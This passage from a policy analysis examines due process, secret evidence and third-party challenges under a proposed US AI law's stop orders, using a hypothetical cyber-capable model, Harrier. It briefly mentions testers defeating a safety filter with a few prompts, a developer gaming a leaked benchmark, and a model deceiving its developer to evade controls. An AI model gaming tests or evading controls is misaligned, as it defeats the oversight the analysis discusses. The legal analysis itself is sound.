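The effect on the developer also depends on what the order stops. If it covers only sales, the developer's researchers can go on using Harrier to build the next model, so the company loses revenue but may not fall behind its competitors. An order that also covered development and internal use would do far more harm to a company where AI does much of the research.

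Deadlines short enough to protect the developer may be too short for good testing. A pilot's case often depends on one flight and a few witnesses, so a two-day hearing can cover it. The department's forecast for Harrier depends on 20 simulated networks, 200 attacks on a filter and a guess about criminals. If a panel had 30 days and could only read reports about these, it would largely have to trust the people who wrote them.

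### What the developer has a right to see

Section 8 entitles the developer to see, at the hearing, everything the Secretary relied on in issuing the order. The text allows for secrecy when the department publishes an order or reports to Congress, but not for this evidence. It also sets no date for handing the evidence over, so the developer might not receive it until the morning of the hearing.

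In Harrier's case, this right could conflict with several kinds of secrecy. The department might use the classified cyber benchmark that the June executive order called for. If it then showed the developer the tasks, the developer could train its next model to do well or badly on them, and the government would need a new benchmark.

Harrier's developer would want to know why the agency cleared a rival's model that took control of 15 of the same 20 networks. The answer is in the rival's test report, which may describe how the model's safeguards work. A federal criminal law forbids officials to disclose companies' trade secrets without legal authority, and lawyers could argue over whether Section 8 gives officials that authority.

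Details of dangerous abilities are often the easiest secrets to share with the developer. Harrier's developer already has the model, and it needs the three prompts that beat the filter to fix the filter. The risk is that other people might read these details in a public court file.

Because the disclosure rule covers only information the Secretary "relied" on, a Secretary can avoid it by leaving evidence out of the order. Suppose an intelligence report about Harrier alarms the Secretary, who then issues an order that cites only the unclassified tests. The developer would spend the hearing attacking evidence that had not persuaded the Secretary. Courts reviewing agency decisions usually expect the record to contain whatever the agency considered, and Congress could use "considered" here instead. The rule also covers only the information behind the provisional order. If the department ran new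 tests during the 45 days and based the final order on them, the hearing provision would not clearly entitle the developer to see the results.

### *Ralls* and the minimum the Constitution requires

If the bill's promise of full disclosure failed, or Congress removed it, a developer would have to rely on the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In March 2012 Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four companies that planned wind farms in Oregon, some near a Navy site. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of senior officials that reviews foreign purchases, restricted access to the sites and stopped construction. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the companies.

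Ralls had met the committee and submitted evidence, but it never learned what evidence the government had. The D.C. Circuit held that this violated due process. Squire Patton Boggs' *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) quotes the court as calling the chance to present evidence "plainly not enough", because Ralls could not tailor its evidence to the government's concerns. Ropes & Gray (2014) reports that the company was entitled to notice of the action, the unclassified evidence behind it and an opportunity to rebut that evidence. According to Jones Day's *DC Circuit Holds That CFIUS Must Provide Due Process* (2014), the court did not require the government to hand over classified evidence.

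The *Ralls* ruling would bind the court that hears challenges under Section 8. It would also have helped Anthropic in June, when, by the company's account, officials gave it only verbal evidence. After *Ralls*, the government produced a large volume of unclassified material and withheld parts of only two documents, according to Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*. That suggests agencies sometimes withhold evidence out of habit and could disclose most of it. But the ruling came nearly two years after the president's order, which would be too late to help a company selling a frontier model.

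*Ralls* may also protect some developers better than others. The company had already bought the wind-farm projects, as Mondaq notes, so the government was taking property it owned. Harrier's developer owns a trained model and would have a similar argument against a stop order. An applicant that has never had permission to release a model would have a weaker argument, since due process mostly protects what people already have. A licensing law like Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act should therefore state what evidence an applicant can see.

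### Secret evidence in the TikTok case

In the TikTok case, the government gave the Supreme Court classified evidence that neither TikTok nor its lawyers could read. The justices said in a footnote that they had relied only on the public record. Gorsuch welcomed this and wrote that secret evidence in court raises "obvious constitutional concerns" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *Classified Evidence in the Tiktok Case*, 2025).

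The public record was strong enough because much of the case was undisputed. Everyone could see how much data the app collected, and Chinese law lets the government there demand data from companies. TikTok mainly argued that China was unlikely to spy through the app because China had better methods. The justices deferred to the government's prediction, which they found to be a reasonable inference from substantial evidence.

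In the Harrier dispute, too, the two sides agree on what the model can do and disagree about what people will do with it. But if the only good evidence on the number of criminal groups is an intercepted conversation, the public record might not be enough. The court would then have to read the secret evidence or decide the case without the most important fact.

### Ways to handle the secrets

Courts and agencies already have methods for handling secret evidence, and different methods suit different kinds of secret. A rival's test report would usually be covered by a protective order, which lets only the developer's outside lawyers and the experts they hire read it, and bars them from describing it to the company. Independent experts are harder to find than outside lawyers because the field is so small. An order could bar an expert from working for any frontier lab for a year afterwards, and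 the developer would have to pay the expert more to make up for that.

Disputes that rely on intelligence reports need lawyers with security clearances. Lawyers for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay read classified files in a secure room and may not tell their clients what the files contain. This lets someone challenge the evidence, but the lawyer can't ask the client whether it is true. A frontier developer may be better placed than a prisoner, since labs that work for the military are likely to have some cleared engineers.

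An unclassified summary of the evidence is sometimes more useful than access for a cleared lawyer. In a 2012 case about an Oregon charity whose assets the Treasury had frozen, the Ninth Circuit held that the government should have considered offering one or the other. For Harrier, the summary might read: "A hostile intelligence service has bought access through a shell company." That reveals no source, but the developer could use it to find the buyer among its customers and cut it off, and the Secretary might then no longer need the order.

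A summary isn't enough for the classified benchmark, because it can't show whether the test is any good. If the benchmark has 400 tasks, the government could draw 40 at random, show them to the developer and retire them. If the developer proves that six are broken, for instance because they count a harmless network scan as an attack, then about 15% of the benchmark is probably faulty, with a likely range of 6% to 30%. The panel could decide whether Harrier would still fail after allowing for that many faulty tasks, and the other 360 tasks would remain secret.

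When none of the evidence can safely be shown to the developer's side, the adjudicator can read it alone. Federal judges need no clearance to do so. But a judge who hears only from the government has nobody to point out weaknesses in the evidence, and few judges could find them unaided in a report on a cyber test. A cleared panel with its own engineers could question the intelligence analyst in a closed session. Britain adds a special advocate to such hearings, a cleared lawyer who argues for the excluded side but generally can't take instructions from it after seeing the secret evidence.

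These arrangements would have to exist before a dispute began. Investigations for high-level clearances often take months, so a lawyer the developer hired on day 0 would probably still be waiting on day 45. The Supreme Court has treated clearances as a matter for the executive branch since 1988, so a department could delay a case by processing the lawyer's forms slowly. Congress could avoid this by requiring the government to clear a few lawyers and engineers for each frontier developer in advance, and to renew their clearances whether or not the developer is in a dispute.

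## Who may contest a finding and whose trust matters

Clearing lawyers and engineers in advance would help Harrier's developer contest a stop order, but it would not help the people Harrier might harm. Under Section 8 of the July FRONTIER Act, only the developer can ask for a hearing or apply to have an order lifted, and the section summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions no other challenger. If the Secretary reviews Harrier and takes no action, the bill gives nobody a way to challenge that.

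### What one-sided appeals do to the error rate

If only developers can appeal, a reviewer can correct decisions that wrongly block a release but not decisions that wrongly allow one. The reviewer can also cause wrongful releases by overturning correct decisions to block a model.

Suppose officials judge 100 models, of which 20 are dangerous, and they misjudge one in five of the safe models and one in five of the dangerous ones. A review body corrects three-quarters of the mistakes it sees but also reverses one in ten correct decisions. As in the earlier example of Kestrel, the biology model, each safe model stopped costs $0.3 billion and each dangerous model released costs $30 billion.

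| Who can ask for review | Safe models stopped | Dangerous models released | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16 | 4 | $125 billion |
| The developer only | 4 | 5.6 | $169 billion |
| The developer and outsiders | 10.4 | 2.6 | $81 billion |

Developer-only appeals free 12 safe models, which saves $3.6 billion, and 1.6 dangerous ones, which costs $48 billion. The savings would exceed the costs only if reviewers freed fewer than about one in 130 of the dangerous models that officials had stopped. These figures don't justify abolishing the developer's appeal, which protects developers from biased or vindictive officials. Developer-only appeals would also rank first if blocking a safe model were as bad as releasing a dangerous one.

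One-sided appeals also pressure officials to stop fewer models. A Secretary who stops too many will lose cases and have the errors described in judges' opinions, but no court will review a decision to allow a release.

### Why refusing to act is hard to challenge

Congress could let people at risk sue a Secretary who fails to act, but unless it does so clearly, courts will usually dismiss their suits. The main obstacle is the US Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners awaiting lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas asked the FDA to act against the use of the drugs, which it had approved only for medical purposes, and the FDA refused. All nine justices ruled against the prisoners, and eight adopted a presumption that courts cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law.

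Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that an agency cannot pursue every violation and knows better than a judge where its staff and money will do most good. He added that an agency that does nothing is not using force against anyone's liberty or property, and that its choice resembles a prosecutor's decision not to charge someone, which courts have long left alone. Goldberg (2017) compares the case with *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner*, in which the Court let drug companies challenge the same agency. Goldberg accepts that the line between action and inaction has flaws but would modify it rather than replace it.

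Justice Thurgood Marshall would have let courts review an agency's refusal to act, while deferring heavily to the agency. For an AI disaster, Rehnquist's weakest argument is that an agency coerces no one when it refuses to act. A Secretary who leaves Harrier on sale has not coerced anyone, but a hospital that loses its network to ransomware is still harmed.

Congress can override the presumption by telling an agency when it must act. The justices cited a union-election law under which the Secretary of Labor "shall" sue after finding probable cause of a violation, so a union member could ask a court to review the Secretary's refusal. Justice William Brennan listed other situations in which courts might step in, including an agency's refusal to enforce its own valid regulation, a pattern of ignoring clear statutory language, and a decision made in return for a bribe.

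Under Section 8 of the July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the Secretary "may" issue an order but "shall" lift one whose conditions the developer has met. A judge could therefore enforce the duty to lift an order, but probably could not review a decision not to issue one.

The FDA's history with animal drugs shows how long inaction can last. In 1977 the agency said that some uses of penicillin and tetracyclines in animal feed were no longer shown to be safe, and proposed to withdraw its approval. It never held hearings on the proposal. Environmental groups sued decades later, but in 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that they could not force the FDA to proceed. The Harvard Law Review discusses the decision in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. FDA*.

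A licensing law would make releases easier to challenge in court, because officials would have to approve each one. In *Chaney*, the Supreme Court distinguished refusals to enforce a law from approvals governed by clear guidelines, such as the Transportation Secretary's approval of a highway through a Memphis park, which citizens could challenge. Under a law like Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, a court could therefore examine the decision that allowed a wrongful release. But a testing deadline could let a release go ahead without any such decision. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on OpenAI's proposals for federal law, notes that developers could ship a model if the government's testers did not finish in time.

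Outsiders who go to court must also have standing, which means a concrete injury of their own that the court could remedy. The doctors in the mifepristone case failed this test. So did Texas and Louisiana in 2023, in their suit to make the federal government arrest more immigrants. A hospital that fears Harrier can show only a small chance that it would be the victim, and a court might find that too speculative.

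### A neighbour's right to a nuclear hearing

Agencies can hear people who would not have standing in court. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, for example, requires the NRC to grant a hearing on a reactor license to any person whose interest may be affected. For a new reactor, the NRC generally presumes that anyone living within about 50 miles qualifies. To get a hearing, the person must also submit at least one objection more specific than general opposition to nuclear power, with supporting facts or expert opinion, usually within 60 days of the public notice.

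New York State and two environmental groups used this right against the Indian Point plant, north of New York City, whose owner applied in 2007 to renew its licenses. The dispute ended in a 2017 settlement in which the owner agreed to close the plant, a decision it also attributed to low electricity prices. The ten years of litigation did less harm than they might have because NRC rules let a plant keep running while a timely renewal application is pending. A developer waiting to release Harrier for the first time would not have that protection.

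Even people who live near a nuclear plant have few rights when they want the regulator to be stricter. In the early 1980s the NRC fined the operator of the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts and ordered it to improve its management. The state's attorney general, Francis Bellotti, asked for a hearing because he thought the order might be too weak. The NRC replied that the only issue was whether the order should stand, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that position in 1983. Anyone may also petition the NRC to take enforcement action, but if it refuses, appeals courts have generally held under *Chaney* that they cannot review the decision.

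Extending the licensing right to AI would require an equivalent of the 50-mile radius. Harrier could reach any company with an internet connection, so a rule based on exposure would let nearly everyone contest a finding. Congress could instead give the right to those who run the kind of system the model has beaten in tests, such as hospitals and grid operators. They would also need advance notice, but the July FRONTIER Act lets developers publish their risk assessments on the day of release, which is too late to object to publishing the weights.

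### Verifiers, states, employees, rivals and a public advocate

Independent verification organisations would usually know the most. But under the July text a verifier would refer an imminent danger to the Secretary only "for consideration", and the Secretary would not have to reply. A verifier also risks little by keeping quiet, because the bill protects it from lawsuits over disasters involving models it assessed, unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Giving verifiers a right to a written answer would take almost no time, but it would not help if the verifier were too close to its client to make the referral.

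State attorneys general do not depend on fees from developers. Under the July text, those who opt in would receive verifiers' reports and referrals, and could sue developers for breaking the transparency and verification rules. Their lawsuit would pause if the federal attorney general brought the same one. They could not request or enforce a stop order.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 for deceptive practices and public nuisance, and in September asked for a temporary injunction (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The injunction would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). He filed the request in a state court in Highlands County (WLRN, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*). OpenAI answered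 that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

The main advantage of this route is that Florida could act without federal permission. But most state attorneys general are elected and may want the publicity of suing a well-known company, and courts in different states could reach different conclusions about the same model. The July bill would have let states keep their generally applicable laws, but Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that its loose drafting might still block state laws that protect patients and consumers.

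Employees may learn of a danger before any verifier does. Lau and colleagues report that a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic, with a warning about existential risk, spread widely in September. But no official is obliged to respond to a resignation letter. The July text includes a confidential channel for reporting safety incidents. The Under Secretary must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of the bill's four triggers for an incident require no harm, and one of these is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls. Some employees will be wrong, or angry about something else, so an employee's report should probably start an inquiry rather than a hearing.

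Rival developers have the expertise and money to contest a release, but also an obvious reason to do so in bad faith. For example, the drug company ViroPharma made 43 filings with the FDA between 2006 and 2012 while it tried to keep generic versions of its antibiotic off the market. The FDA rejected its petition in 2012 and approved the generics the same day. Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti (2016) found that the agency denied about nine in ten petitions of this type between 2011 and 2015. If a frontier model is out of date in five months, a rival would need to delay its release by only a few weeks to benefit. Rivals should be free to submit evidence, with penalties for false statements, but not to demand a hearing.

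The European Union's AI Act lets a narrower group complain to the regulator about breaches: companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model. These companies depend on the model, so they know about it but also have a reason to want it on the market.

A public advocate would be a standing office with security-cleared staff that argues a model is more dangerous than the Secretary thinks. Many US states have a similar office that represents households when utilities ask to raise prices. The advocate could file early, would have no product to sell and would deal with the same issues repeatedly. It would need a panel to appeal to, since a court might refuse to hear one part of the executive branch sue another. If the president could dismiss the advocate, it would be least reliable when the president favours the developer.

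Congress could limit the delay from a challenge by making developers wait only when they are about to publish a model's weights. A model on the developer's own servers would stay on sale during the challenge. A verifier, an opted-in state attorney general or the advocate could demand written reasons within seven days, and a panel could review those reasons on paper. At the $30 million a month assumed for pausing Kestrel, a week's wait would cost about $7 million.

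### When losers accept a decision

Psychologists have studied why people accept rulings that go against them. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker had students play rival companies in a business game, then held a hearing to decide whether one side had cheated. In some hearings each side's own lawyer presented its case, while in others an investigator working for the judge gathered the evidence. Students thought the hearing fairer when their side controlled its own presentation, even when they lost.

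Thibaut and Walker thought that people valued this control because it helped them win. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) found that people also value a say that cannot affect the outcome. They let some students comment on a work target only after the experimenter had set it. These students rated the process fairer than students who had no say did, but less fair than those who spoke beforehand. This should worry anyone designing an AI tribunal, since a hearing that cannot change the Secretary's mind might still leave people feeling well treated.

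For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. People who thought the police and courts had treated them fairly were more likely to regard the law as legitimate, largely regardless of whether they had got what they wanted. Those who regarded it as legitimate reported obeying it more. These are correlations, and law-abiding people may just think better of the police. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep (2017) reviewed the research and concluded that nobody had established that fair treatment causes people to comply.

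A frontier developer differs greatly from a Chicago motorist. Its board owes duties to shareholders and will appeal if the expected gain exceeds the legal bill, even if the hearing officer was polite. Still, there is some evidence that fairness affects companies. Lind and three colleagues (1993) studied federal lawsuits, some involving corporations, that had gone to non-binding arbitration. Litigants who thought the hearing was fair were more likely to accept the award rather than demand a trial. But the sums were tiny compared with the value of a frontier model, and litigants who liked the award may have rated the hearing as fairer because of it.

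The research is hardest to apply to the public, who would bear most of the harm from a wrongful release. They would take no part in the process and would judge it from news reports.

### What the public wants

Polls show strong support for government power over AI but little trust in those who would use it. In a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024, 62% of American adults had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly. The survey predates the current administration and the events of 2026. A Gallup survey in spring 2025 found that more people favoured safety tests by independent experts than tests by the government or the companies.

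More recent polls are less useful here. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cite an AI Policy Institute poll in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* (Office of Rep. Lieu), in which 86% of voters backed a required shutdown capability. Hashim and colleagues mention a poll in which voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown. Neither poll shows whether voters would rather have a Secretary, a tribunal or a judge decide about Harrier, a question few of them can have considered. The Gallup answer comes closest. It favours a role for outside experts in testing but doesn't show who respondents think should make the final decision.

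### Revenge and capture

A right to contest an order does little for a company that is afraid to use it. After the June order against Anthropic, an adviser to several frontier labs told Politico that companies were "walking on eggshells a little bit", according to PYMNTS. The fear is reasonable, since a federal judge later found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in the separate dispute over military contracts.

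Other people fear that the companies will control the officials. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a coalition letter complaining that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into what unreleased models can do. Lau and colleagues report that the leading AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump on 29 September, weeks after he had called AI safety warnings a "hoax". According to reporting summarised by Hashim and colleagues, AI interests are likely to spend far more on the 2028 election than they did on the midterms. The Commerce Department also exists partly to promote American business. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it both promoted and policed nuclear power.

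Current law protects better against a vindictive Secretary than a captured one, because courts can eventually review an order but, under *Chaney*, generally cannot review a failure to issue one. Moving the decision to a panel would help with both problems, but a panel chosen from a small industry could also be captured.

### Published reasons, redactions and reports to Congress

Publishing reasons can discourage both abuses, because competitors, journalists and judges can then compare cases. It may also increase trust. In an experiment by Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues (2014), explaining a decision afterwards could make it seem as legitimate as letting people watch officials make it. That is encouraging for AI disputes, where much of the hearing would have to be secret. But a well-written explanation can also persuade people to accept a bad decision.

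The publication rule in the July bill doesn't cover provisional orders or refusals to lift an order. The public also wouldn't learn if the Secretary had received a verifier's warning and done nothing. The rule would still improve on the present framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, notes that outsiders don't know which models the present framework covers.

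Redactions limit what readers can check. An order on Harrier could reveal that testers beat the filter 3 times in 200 attempts without revealing how, and readers could still compare that rate with a rival filter's. If officials also blacked out the numbers, readers would have to take the conclusion on trust. For verifiers' reports, only federal officials and state attorneys general who have opted in could dispute a redaction, and the Under Secretary would decide. The bill also exempts the government's copies from freedom-of-information requests, so a reporter could not sue for the full text.

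The four congressional committees that receive each order could read any classified annex, which newspapers cannot do, and would learn within seven days if the order ended. Members who found the evidence weak could hold a hearing but could not describe classified details to the public, so voters would hear one party's senators call the order sound and the other's call it baseless.

The Secretary's twice-yearly reports to Congress would not have to mention the warnings the Secretary declined to act on. Congress could require the reports to include those warnings, and the reasons for each refusal, by adding a sentence or two to the bill.
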